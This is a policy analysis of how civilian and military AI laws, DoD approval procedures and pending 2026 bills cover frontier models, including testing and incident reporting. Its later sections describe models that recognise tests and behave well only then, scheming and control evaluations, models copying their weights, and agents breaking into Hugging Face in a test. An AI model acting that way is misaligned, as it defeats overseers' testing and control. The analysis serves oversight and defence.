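**An exclusivity test** exempts an AI system only if it is used solely for listed purposes, such as military ones. The Commission proposed this test in 2021, and it is the law today with a longer list of purposes. It works well when one product serves both civilian and military markets, because the company keeps its duties even if it also sells to a ministry. It fails when an agency has a separate version that it uses only for intelligence, since that version is exempt no matter how much fine-tuning has changed it. A company can get the same result by selling a separate defense edition.

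Civilian AI rules can also affect the military despite such exemptions. Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* argues that the boundary of a military carve-out is "porous" at best when a technology is dual-use, since civilian rules shape which products companies build and what they cost. The paper describes this as a risk to the armed forces and calls for defense officials to take part in debates on civilian rules. The effect is partly welcome for people worried about military AI, because an army that buys an ordinary commercial model gets one that has been through the tests civilian law requires. If those tests become expensive, however, companies have a stronger reason to create a separate defense version.

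One way to narrow the exemptions is to regulate the model itself, regardless of who buys it. The EU's chapter on general-purpose models already does this in part. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would do it through emergency powers that let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless it provides otherwise, a suspension or restriction order would also cover any version made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the model's weights. This avoids the splitting problem, because giving a version a new purpose would not exempt it.

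But a model cannot file a report or obey an order, so the law must still name a responsible person for each version. An order under the bill would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and any other person who knowingly acts in concert with them. This probably does not include an American intelligence agency running its own copy. In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court applied a long-standing presumption that "person" in a federal statute does not include the federal government. The bill could overcome this presumption by naming agencies, but it does not name any.

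One way to narrow the exemptions is to cover military and national-security AI by default and record each exception. Under the necessity test that the European Center wanted for national security, a government would have had to justify each exemption. The Biden administration's framework similarly allowed waivers for high-impact uses. The Clean Air Act contains an older, statutory version of this approach. After *Hancock v. Train*, Congress amended the act to make federal facilities obey state permit rules, but let the president exempt a particular source of pollution in the "paramount interest of the United States". The president must renew each exemption annually and report it to Congress with reasons.

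A similar clause in the law on hazardous waste shows how narrow an exception can be. In 1995, after former workers at a secret Air Force site near Groom Lake, Nevada, sued over the burning of toxic waste, President Clinton exempted the site from provisions that would have required it to disclose classified information. The rules on handling the waste still applied. In the AI example, a ministry or agency could obtain an exception from publishing test results and still have to run the tests. But later presidents kept renewing the exemption, so even a time-limited exception can become more or less permanent.

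This last technique suits the agency's copy best, because the agency must either meet the requirement or leave a record that it did not. The record is useful only if someone outside the agency can read it. Under the legal limits above, only a member state's own parliament or the US Congress could impose such a rule on an intelligence service and be reasonably confident that it would stand. For the ministry's license, duties on the model seem sufficient, and the EU could impose those alone.

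### Whether the 2026 federal proposals reach agencies

Unlike the states, Congress has power over federal agencies, but the main federal proposals of 2026 place nearly all their duties on companies.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (US House of Representatives, 2026). It defines a "frontier developer" as an entity that has trained a frontier model and that, with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Like SB 53's revenue test, this leaves out government agencies. The draft also borrows SB 53's exclusion of lawful federal activity from "catastrophic risk". It would establish a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in law. CAISI would consult the Department of Defense and produce resources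 to help agencies evaluate AI systems, but these provisions would not require any evaluations.

The FRONTIER Act, which the same two members introduced on July 23, is less clear. It drops the revenue test for its lowest tier, so a frontier developer is any "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations. An agency that trained such a model from scratch could arguably qualify. But the model must also be available or in use in interstate or foreign commerce, a condition that a classified system that never leaves the government is unlikely to meet. Only developers in a higher tier, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years, must write a safety plan and undergo audits. The bill also includes the lawful-activity exclusion. An agency that only fine-tunes someone else's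 model seems to fall outside the definition.

Other parts of the bill also suggest that it was not written for government-held models. The Secretary of Commerce would notify the commerce and judiciary committees of Congress about emergency orders, but not the armed services or intelligence committees. The US attorney general would enforce the penalties but normally represents federal agencies in court. To cover government-held models, Congress would have to name agencies as developers, choose a recipient for their reports that can handle classified information, and find a remedy other than fines.

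The bill narrows the exemption for companies that supply the military. A developer that deploys a model under national-security secrecy obligations could postpone its public report, but it would have to send the report to the Department of Commerce by the day of deployment. If the developer redacted a published report, Commerce would get the full text, whereas SB 53 lets the company keep that text in its own files. The bill also has no counterpart to SB 53's federal-contract clause, and a Department of Defense contract could not override an act of Congress as it can override a California statute. One practical problem is that the bill leaves later regulations to settle how a company would report a classified deployment to a civilian department.

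These provisions would largely replace the state rules. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill's preemption clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that preemption would have lasted three years under the June draft, while the July bill sets no end date. The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee, where it was still pending in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

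OpenAI addresses its blueprint's requirements to companies as well. Its main safeguard is a mandatory evaluation by CAISI before "public release", but a model that an agency builds for itself is never publicly released. CAISI could not block a release, and the company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. National-security agencies would mainly help by lending staff, data and classified computers to CAISI. The blueprint would bind agencies only as buyers, by barring them from procuring products that rely on unevaluated frontier models for sensitive settings. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the blueprint, ranks this "procurement gate" among its most important requirements but warns that the evaluation methods behind it do not exist yet. The gate would apply to the ministry's purchase in the earlier example, but it would apply to the agency's fine-tuned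 copy only if the rules treated that copy as a new model that needed its own evaluation.

Anthropic's proposals have stronger enforcement but much the same target. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, places security duties on "frontier developers" and would let the government block dangerous deployments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November piece by the company's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the plan as regulation of "all frontier AI companies", and the plan is hard to read as binding an agency that trains its own model. For most of the five elements, this gap is limited as long as companies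 build nearly all frontier models. A speed limit would depend more on full coverage, because a government laboratory outside the limit could continue the process it was meant to slow.

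## Testing and approval before military use

Civilian laws rarely cover a model that an agency adapts and runs itself, so the military's own approval procedures determine whether anyone tests it. The Department of Defense has had a procedure for autonomous weapons since 2012. Congress added a wider assessment program in 2025, and several bills from 2026 would go further. These measures differ in which systems they cover and in whether they apply during development or only when forces are about to use a system. The timing matters especially for frontier models, because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing.

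### Directive 3000.09

Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the weapons enter service. The policy dates from November 2012 and was last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). According to Basumallik and colleagues, formal development requires approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second approval, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

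Before development, the officials review the weapon's design, since there is little to test. They check that the weapon would finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intends or, if it can't, would stop or ask for new instructions. They also look at the risk to bystanders, the plan for realistic tests and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they want test results, including evidence that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts and that trained operators understand it and can switch it off.

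The directive's main standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Someone has to assess the conditions and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate without a person controlling each shot. The phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), so officials have a lot of freedom to decide whether a weapon meets the standard. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews for an urgent military need.

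The directive applies only to weapon systems and excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms. A drone that uses a frontier model to choose and attack targets would need both approvals, but a language model that ranks targets for an analyst would probably need neither. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that runs the kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, which would extend the reviews to some of the most consequential military uses of frontier AI. One difficulty is that the review before development assumes that the Department designs the weapon from the start, whereas a company has usually trained a frontier model long before a military program adopts it.

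NSPM-11, President Trump's memorandum of June 2026, ordered the Department to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. CSIS notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. As of early December 2026, no revised version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is the best guide to current practice. The memorandum's stated aims, as Basumallik and colleagues quote them, are to account for "rapidly evolving capabilities" and to adopt AI that respects the chain of command. Either a stricter or a looser directive could meet those aims.

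### Section 1533 of the defense act for 2026

Congress took a broader approach in the defense act for fiscal year 2026. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (U.S. Congress, 2025) creates a team under the Department's chief digital and AI officer. Its members come from the military departments, the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the offices responsible for information technology, research and acquisition. The team writes a standard framework for assessing AI models, which the secretary of defense must then use to assess every "major artificial intelligence system".

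The Department had to set up the team by June 1, 2026, and has until January 1, 2027, to name the organizations that will lead on AI in particular fields. The framework is due by June 1, 2027, and the assessments by January 1, 2028, just over two years after the law took effect. The secretary must brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of each step. Basumallik and colleagues point out that companies release new frontier models many times a year, so the Department may have replaced many of the models it uses today before anyone has to assess them.

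The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, security requirements and rules on how developers document their work. It must also include a procedure for using other agencies' assessments, which could save a lot of repeated work on commercial models. But Congress set no performance threshold itself, and section 1533 does not require the Department to assess a system before deploying it or to withdraw one that performs badly.

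The definition of a major system narrows the program further. A system has to meet three conditions:

- it is part of an important information system or materially affects one, meaning a system whose compromise would do serious harm;
- at least 500 people in the Department use it each year;
- it supports military operations, training or planning, or other functions of the Department such as administration.

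The definition also excludes a system that the Department uses only for research, development, testing or evaluation and has not deployed operationally. Basumallik and colleagues argue that these exclusions may cover the frontier of the Department's own AI work, where the stakes are highest and monitoring is hardest. They seem right. A threshold of 500 users keeps the number of assessments manageable, but the number of users is a poor guide to how much damage a tool could do. An agent that 40 specialists use to break into foreign networks would not qualify, though a chatbot for drafting personnel memos easily could. The framework might still apply in some form to systems with fewer users, since the team must also write guidelines for evaluating future models, but the secretary has no clear duty to assess those systems.

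### Written approval under the Gillibrand bill

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), uses a different trigger. Its section 3 applies to "high-consequence" applications, whatever the number of users. The secretary would have 180 days to set up a process for designating them, and the bill names several categories that must be on the list:

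- selecting targets for nuclear weapons, or launching or detonating them;
- supporting lethal targeting, for example by recommending targets;
- supporting cyber operations likely to have effects outside the Department's own systems;
- autonomous weapons, including those that an operator supervises;
- certain analysis of individuals within the United States.

The secretary could add other categories. The bill's definition of a high-consequence application also mentions time-sensitive decision support and mission-critical logistics, but the mandatory list omits them, so they may be covered only if the secretary adds them.

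No such application could go into operational use until a senior official had determined in writing that it met the bill's requirements. The official must rank at least as high as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Before approving, the official would have to ensure that the Department had completed eight things:

- realistic developmental and operational testing, under adversarial conditions where feasible;
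- a legal and policy review;
- documentation of the intended missions, known limitations and ways the system can fail;
- clear procedures for trained operators to activate, override or stop it;
- fallback procedures in case it degrades, behaves strangely or fails;
- logs and records good enough for an investigation;
- continuous monitoring after deployment;
- suitable training, doctrine and tactics.

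In developmental testing, engineers check that a system meets its specifications, and in operational testing, ordinary users try it in realistic conditions. The list is sensible, and a named official would find it harder to claim ignorance after a failure. But the requirements apply only "as appropriate to the application", and although testing must be "sufficient to assess" performance and reliability, the bill sets no minimum standard for either. Read literally, it would allow an official to approve a system that had performed poorly in thorough tests.

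The secretary would also have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before the first deployment, with a summary of the tests, the main safeguards and the names of the accountable decision-makers. In extraordinary circumstances, the notice could come afterwards. The committees could object, but the bill would give them no power to stop the deployment. The duty applies to the initial deployment of a category of application, so once the Department had reported its first target-recommending system, it could argue that later ones needed approval but no new notice.

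Section 3 does not cover development, because the bill defines operational deployment to exclude testing, training, evaluation and experimentation in a controlled environment. A system must undergo developmental tests before it enters use, but an agency could train a dangerous model and experiment with it indefinitely without approval under Section 3. This exclusion makes less sense for a model that might escape from its test environment than for a weapon, which is fairly harmless while it stays on the test range.

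### The Coons-Reed verification rules

The Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill for fiscal year 2027, reported on June 15 as *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), covers earlier stages of development. Its AI sections largely follow the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) by Senators Coons and Reed. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee text would put the directive's review process into statute. Operators would have to be able to supervise a covered system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control. The system would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

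Under the bill as Coons and Reed introduced it, the under secretary for research and engineering would review each system twice. Before the Department began prototyping or formal development, the under secretary would verify much the same things as the directive's design review. Before fielding, the under secretary would consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and verify that operators could use the system with appropriate judgment, that its safety and cybersecurity features were in place, and that a monitoring regime would detect changes in its data, environment or use. This process is simpler than the directive's, which requires three officials to sign. It also gives both decisions to the official in charge of developing new technology and removes the policy under secretary's separate approval.

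A verification would last three years and would extend to any "substantially similar variant". Those terms may suit a missile better than a frontier model, which can change a good deal in three years through updates and fine-tuning. Whether an updated model needed a new verification during that period would depend largely on whether the Department treated it as a variant. The testing provisions partly compensate for this by requiring appropriate tests of changes made after initial operational testing, to ensure that critical safety features still worked. The director of operational test and evaluation, the Department's chief independent tester, would decide how much additional testing a new "operating state" needed.

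It is unclear how far the Coons-Reed bill would apply to frontier models that are not part of a weapon. It covers any "autonomous weapon system or artificial intelligence capability", which on its face includes a chatbot, although some of the bill's criteria concern engagements with targets and make no sense for a chatbot. The bill exempts nonlethal cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". The last exception could arguably cover an AI agent that plans a campaign by itself, while a simpler tool that only answers an officer's questions might still have to be verified, even though the agent has the greater need for verification. The negotiators could fix this by defining "artificial intelligence capability" and stating which exceptions apply to it.

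Another exception covers a weapon without continuous human monitoring, if the secretary has reviewed it and found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The secretary would have to notify the defense committees, and any one of them could block the exception by objecting within 30 days. This veto is the strongest power over an individual system that any of these proposals gives Congress, but it is legally weak because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overrule an executive decision without passing a new law.

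### The House's sections 1512 and 1513

By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its defense bill, while the Senate's version was still the committee's text (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). The House bill's main AI sections come from a May 2026 subcommittee draft, published in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

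Section 1512 is mostly about speed. The chief digital and AI officer would set up a framework with the objective of deploying AI systems on the Department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. The January strategy memo already orders this, so the section would write the Department's own target into law. The framework would include adversarial tests and supply-chain checks, and it would have to comply with existing test and evaluation requirements, some of which are policies that the Department can rewrite. The officer would also have to measure how long it takes to evaluate and deploy a model and report every year on progress toward the 30-day objective. The section requires no similar report on test results, so officials would have a clearer incentive to deploy models quickly than to test them thoroughly.

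Section 1513 would require the Department to update its policies, including Directive 3000.09, within a year. The updated policies would have to cover AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, such as tools for planning operations, developing targets or choosing munitions. This scope is the most useful part of the section because the current directive mostly does not cover such systems.

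The section lists topics for the policies, including approval, operator override, auditability, operational testing and periodic reevaluation, but leaves the Department to set the standards. One topic is procedures for fielding capabilities rapidly after a material change to a model or its data, when a new test would be most valuable. Basumallik and colleagues quote a later addition that requires the policies to preserve human command responsibility for the use of force. They consider the Senate text far more detailed, with a more clearly defined minimum standard.

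Suppose the Department fine-tunes a frontier model to recommend targets, 60 analysts use it on a classified network, and a human commander approves every strike.

| Rule | During development | At deployment | Does it cover the 60-user model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (in force) | Approval of the design | Approval before fielding | Probably not, as the model is not a weapon system |
| Section 1533 (in force) | Nothing | Assessment by January 2028, not a condition of use | No, too few users |
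| Gillibrand bill, section 3 | Nothing | Written approval before operational use | Yes |
| Coons-Reed bill (largely in the Senate committee's text) | Verification before prototyping | Verification before fielding | Unclear |
| House section 1512 | Nothing | Faster deployment under existing test rules | Only if it runs on a shared platform |
| House section 1513 | Left to the Department | Left to the Department | Yes |

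Only the directive and the Coons-Reed rules clearly require a decision before development, and that decision is about a plan. None of these rules requires testing a model during training, before it gains access to tools or networks. If an agency trained a frontier model from scratch, Congress would need to add a rule for that stage.

### Failure rates set in advance

A testing requirement is weak if officials can decide after the test what counts as a good result. In *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for deceptive behavior, recommends that defense and intelligence agencies set acceptable failure rates before testing. The agencies would record the rates in the test and evaluation master plan, which sets out how a program will test a system, and compare the test results with those rates.

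Apollo's proposal adds two kinds of evaluation to the military's existing test process. Scheming evaluations check for signs that a model is pursuing its own goals and hiding this from its operators. Control evaluations test whether the safeguards around a model would hold if it tried to defeat them. Apollo has a professional interest in more such tests, but its main recommendation, which prevents a program under pressure from lowering its standard after a disappointing result, is ordinary good practice.

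The proposal would fit into several of the texts with little redrafting. Section 1533 already calls for performance standards, and the Coons-Reed bill requires systems to meet "defined safety, security, and effectiveness parameters" without specifying them. Congress could leave the numbers to the approving official, who would have to record a maximum failure rate before testing starts and explain any later change. Someone would still have to define failure, which is easy when a drone attacks the wrong vehicle and much harder when a model gives a commander subtly bad advice.

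A stated failure rate also determines how much testing is necessary. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time, independently of its other trials. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the testers need enough trials to push that chance down to 5% or less:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

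Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials, or about 3,000, without a failure. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse, the system would pass all of them at most one time in 20. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives the approximate number of trials needed.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
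| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If one failure occurs, the testers need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim that the system fails less than once in 1,000 trials. A good system can also fail the test by chance. A model that fails once in 10,000 trials on average, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials.

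The time needed to run 3,000 trials depends on the system. Computers can run text or simulation trials in parallel, and meeting the Department's 30-day target would take only 100 a day. Field trials with aircraft, troops and jamming would take more than eight years at one a day. Weapons testers therefore have to get most of their data from simulation and use a few live trials to check that the simulation is realistic. Most live tests would be unable to demonstrate a failure rate as low as 1 in 10,000, the minimum requirement for the highest safety integrity level in engineering.

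The result applies only to the version tested. If a company updates a model four times a year, repeating the full series each time would take about 12,000 trials a year. Testers can reasonably run fewer trials after a minor update, but then they are relying on a judgment that the change was minor, and the 95% figure no longer strictly applies.

### Models that recognize a test

The calculation assumes that a model behaves the same way in a trial as it does in use. That is a safe assumption for an engine, which cannot detect that it is on a test stand, but a frontier model may be able to recognize a test. Test scenarios tend to be tidier than real work, and researchers have found statements in models' written reasoning that a task looks like an evaluation. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, 3,000 trials without a failure show only that it rarely fails under test conditions.

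For example, a model might misbehave in 2% of real missions, 20 times the permitted rate of 1 in 1,000, but behave perfectly whenever it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 99.9% of tests, its failure rate per trial is 0.001 × 0.02, or 1 in 50,000, and it has about a 94% chance of passing all 2,995 trials. Even with ten times as many trials, it would pass them all more often than not. If it recognized every test, no number of trials would reveal the problem.

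But if the same model recognized only 90% of the trials, it would fail 1 in 500 trials on average and have less than a 1% chance of passing. Large samples therefore still catch models that are bad at detecting tests, and testers gain a lot from making trials harder to distinguish from real work. They can run a model on live data without acting on its output, or use a honeypot, a staged opportunity to misbehave that resembles a normal task. Apollo Research suggests that the defense AI institutes authorized by section 224 of the 2026 act could build prototypes for defense settings. The armed forces have long experience staging realistic exercises, though a model that sees the same exercise repeatedly may learn to recognize it.

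Control evaluations assume that the model may misbehave. Testers have it attack its own safeguards and measure how often monitors and access limits stop it. This doesn't require the model to be honest about its intentions, but a weak attack can make the safeguards look more effective than they are. For a model with access to weapons or networks, it makes sense to set an acceptable failure rate for the whole system, including the safeguards, and not only for the model.

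The testing requirements in Gillibrand's section 3 and in the House sections do not mention the possibility that a model may recognize when it is being tested. The Coons-Reed bill comes closer by requiring "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", which a determined tester could read to include this. Both Senate bills also require monitoring after deployment, which is probably their best protection against a model that performs well only in tests. But monitoring finds failures only after they happen, so it suits systems whose early failures would be tolerable.

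### Whether the testers exist

All of these schemes need people who can design tests and resist pressure to approve a system. Congress created the office of the director of operational test and evaluation in 1983 so that the offices that develop and buy weapons would not be the ones to judge whether the weapons work. The military services run most operational tests, while the director's office oversees the test plans and reports on the results.

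In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the office's staff cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. The Department's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, though Congress could restore the money. The committee text that relies on the office would also give it more work. Under the Coons-Reed bill, the director would have to ensure that every covered system works in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries, "regardless of the acquisition pathway or test and evaluation oversight status". This would include smaller programs that the office does not currently oversee.

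Section 1533 does not name the director's office as a member of its team, although the secretary may add it. The Senate committee's bill may also move some testing away from that office. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, the commander of a proposed command for robotics and autonomous systems would become the main operational test authority for such systems. Arms Control Association reports that the same command would be responsible for training forces with these systems and for using them in operations. The commander would know the systems well but would also have a stake in getting them into service quickly. The final law would need to state whether the director could overrule the commander's test results.

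Other provisions deal with test facilities and standards. Section 213 of the House Armed Services Committee's draft calls for a register of test facilities across the country, including those of universities and private companies, and allows regional test hubs. The institutes under section 224 could develop test methods for defense AI. Section 6603 of the 2026 act requires the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer to set testing standards in proportion to risk. These measures may help over several years, but they don't replace experienced staff, and people who can evaluate frontier models are scarce and expensive to hire. If Congress passed the Coons-Reed duties and accepted the budget cut, the director's office would have many more systems to check with a third of its former funding. It would probably have to rely largely on tests run by the services and the companies whose systems it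 was supposed to judge.

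## Reporting incidents and dangerous model behavior

Testing before deployment misses some faults, especially in a model that behaves better when it detects a test. The armed forces can fix these faults only if someone notices them and reports them to an official who can act. No federal program yet tracks AI incidents comprehensively, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (2026), an alert from Wiley Rein, a law firm that advises government contractors.

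Three proposals for incident reporting are pending in Congress. Section 1501 of the House defense bill would create a reporting program for the whole Department of Defense. Section 5 of the Gillibrand bill would write a reporting duty into contracts with companies that supply frontier models. The Senate committee's defense bill would set up an incident repository for lethal weapons and targeting. The House has passed its bill, but LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) records that a Senate vote to take up the committee's text failed 50 to 46 on July 14.

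| | House section 1501 | Gillibrand bill, section 5 | Senate committee's repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Not specified; troops, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors may use a protected channel | Companies that develop or provide a frontier model under a Department contract | Not specified; the secretary of defense sets the procedures |
| What counts | Harm, operation outside approved limits, serious loss of performance, near misses, exploitable weaknesses | Theft of weights, espionage, tampering, serious vulnerabilities, "materially concerning model behavior" | Malfunctions, unintended behavior and near misses, only in lethal autonomous weapons and lethal-targeting AI |
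| Deadline | "Prompt" | 72 hours or 7 days, depending on the incident | None |
| Who receives the report | An official whom the secretary chooses | The under secretary for research and engineering, then at least six other offices | A central repository in the Department |
| Whether Congress is told | Annual report from 2027 to 2031 | Notice of each incident within 7 days | No notice of incidents; a general annual report until 2037 |
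| Protection for the person reporting | No retaliation by the Department for a good-faith report alone | None | Operators may raise certain concerns without reprisal |

### The Gillibrand contract clause

The Gillibrand bill, introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 2, has the most exact wording. The secretary would have to include the clause in covered contracts signed 30 days or more after enactment, and add it to older contracts within 90 days. Covered contracts would include almost any agreement to develop, train, fine-tune, evaluate, host or supply AI for the Department. But the duty would apply only to companies that develop or provide a frontier model, and a model would count as "frontier" only if the secretary designated it, so the clause would bind no one if the secretary designated no models.

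The bill defines a covered incident as any of the following:

- theft of model weights or unauthorized access to them, including credible evidence of an attempt, and including a model's own attempts to copy weights out or break into systems that hold them;
- attempts by a foreign adversary to reach sensitive information, systems or intellectual property, for example through an insider;
- a compromise of the software, hardware, cloud or data supply chain that could affect what the Department receives;
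- tampering with training data, system prompts, safety filters, monitoring systems, evaluation pipelines or update mechanisms;
- the discovery of a material vulnerability, backdoor or failure of access controls;
- materially concerning model behavior that the company has not already disclosed to the Department;
- anything else for which the secretary decides that timely notice is necessary.

The company has 72 hours from discovery to report theft, foreign espionage, a supply-chain compromise or tampering, and 7 days to report a vulnerability or concerning behavior. The 7-day period starts when the company discovers something that the Department's guidance lists or that "a reasonable person would deem likely to be material", so a company could not gain time by debating internally whether the behavior was serious. The catch-all category has no deadline. The company only has to report what it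 knows at the time and send updates later.

"Materially concerning model behavior" is the most unusual part of the definition. It includes deception, evasion of safeguards and unauthorized autonomous action. It also includes materially increased capability for cyberattack, capabilities related to chemical or biological weapons, and automated research, either in national-security fields or toward more powerful AI. Several of these are abilities that a developer measures, so a company that found its next model to be much better at hacking would have to report this within a week, even if the model had never misbehaved. The Department already requires contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, but that rule concerns compromised networks and defense information and would not normally cover what a model can do.

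The wording leaves three points unclear. A company that had once told the Department that its models sometimes deceive users could argue that it had "previously disclosed" the behavior and need not report new cases. A weakness that would let someone steal weights seems to fall under both the 72-hour and the 7-day rule. Frontier laboratories already use their models for research, so they would need to know when automated research becomes materially concerning. The secretary would have to issue guidance with examples within 90 days. That guidance could settle all three points, but it could also define most behavior as immaterial.

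The secretary would have to notify Congress's two armed services committees within 7 days of receiving an initial report. The notice would include a summary of the incident, its suspected cause, its likely effect on the Department and the response so far. The bill doesn't mention the intelligence committees, which normally oversee the NSA. The notice provision also mistakenly refers to reports under subsection (b), which deals with guidance, instead of subsection (c), which contains the reporting duty.

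### The Senate committee's version of the clause

Section 1634 of the committee's defense bill in the U.S. Senate shares much of this design. Without requiring a designation by the secretary, it applies to contractors that have AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total and have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years. It also covers contractors that build on such a developer's model, so a software firm could not avoid reporting on the grounds that another company made the model. The section also requires companies to describe their security practices.

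The committee kept the 72-hour deadline, but a company would have to notify the secretary only after learning of anything that presents "an acute national security risk", a phrase the bill does not define. For incidents below that level, the company would have to certify every 90 days that its earlier submissions were still accurate and complete, so the secretary might not learn of a less urgent problem for three months. The committee kept cyberattack, deception, evasion of safeguards and unauthorized action on its list of concerning behavior. It dropped chemical and biological capabilities and automated research, although a general phrase about other behavior that could affect national security might still cover them.

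Dropping automated research from the list seems like a mistake. It is one of the few kinds of progress a government would want to hear about before anything dangerous came of it, and the company doing the research may be the only one that can see it happening.

### The House program

Section 1501, in the text the House Armed Services Committee published in May, covers much more of the Department's own work. It applies to incidents and vulnerabilities arising from the development, testing, procurement, fielding or operation of AI systems within the Department. Covered incidents include events in which a system causes unintended harm, operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits, or performs much worse than it should in realistic conditions. They also include near misses, meaning behavior that could foreseeably have caused significant harm. A covered vulnerability is an exploitable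 weakness or systemic issue that could, among other things, affect a mission or lead to unauthorized behavior.

The official in charge would sort each report by whether it needs a response across the Department, within one program, or locally. An incident that needs a Department-wide response would require a written correction plan, and someone would have to confirm that any fixes in the plan were in place "before continued operational use". This is the only provision in the three designs that could take a faulty system out of use. Whether it applies depends on how widely the official thinks the Department must respond, not directly on how serious the fault is. A lethal error in a tool that one small unit uses might count as a program-level matter. The official would then coordinate whatever response seemed appropriate and could let use continue.

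The program would also need quick access to logs, system data and model information. Investigators could do little without these records, but a company might hold them, and the bill does not specify whether contractors would have to hand them over.

Other parts of section 1501 are vague. The secretary must require "prompt" reporting, which could mean an hour or a month, and the text does not identify who has to report, which Wiley Rein also finds unclear. The secretary could give the job to the chief digital and AI officer, who under the same bill would be trying to deploy new models within 30 days of their release. That officer would know the systems well but have an interest in keeping them running. Congress would receive only an annual report with the number of incidents, the main trends and any recommendations. The report would be unclassified, with an optional classified annex, so the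 public might see at least the totals.

### The Senate repository

The idea of an incident repository comes from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which he developed with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Coons-Reed bill did not include one when introduced. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee's text incorporates substantial portions of Kelly and Subramanyam's proposal.

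The repository would collect operational incidents, failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The secretary would have to write procedures that require reports of events such as a malfunction that affects the use of force or a breakdown between operator and machine. The procedures would also cover a system that selects a target contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed", so the Department would have a record of the error even if a person caught it in time. The secretary would then have to analyze the reports for trends and share the findings across the Department.

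Rocco's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who argues that reports of failures and unexpected behavior would help the military use AI safely and would strengthen its readiness. That is plausible, because without such reports, a unit with a faulty system would have no dependable way to learn that another unit had already seen the same fault.

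The committee made two important changes to Kelly's bill. It dropped a requirement to give the congressional defense committees a classified briefing on the repository at least twice a year. The secretary would still send an annual report on how the Department was carrying out the section, but the report would not have to discuss any incident. The committee also limited the section to lethal autonomous weapons and AI that supports lethal targeting, so the repository would not have to include incidents such as an agent breaking out of a military test network or a model leaking intelligence files.

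Protection for people who report is also narrow. A separate training provision gives operators a way to raise concerns about a weapon's reliability or controls "without fear of reprisal", but it does not mention engineers, testers or contractors, who may be the most likely to notice a strange change in a model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test in July 2026, and California's rules did not require the company to report the incident. The Gillibrand clause would have applied if OpenAI had already had a defense contract containing it and the secretary had designated the company's models. It would have applied even though the test was unrelated to the contract, because the clause covers any model the contractor has developed or trained, including one the Department has never seen.

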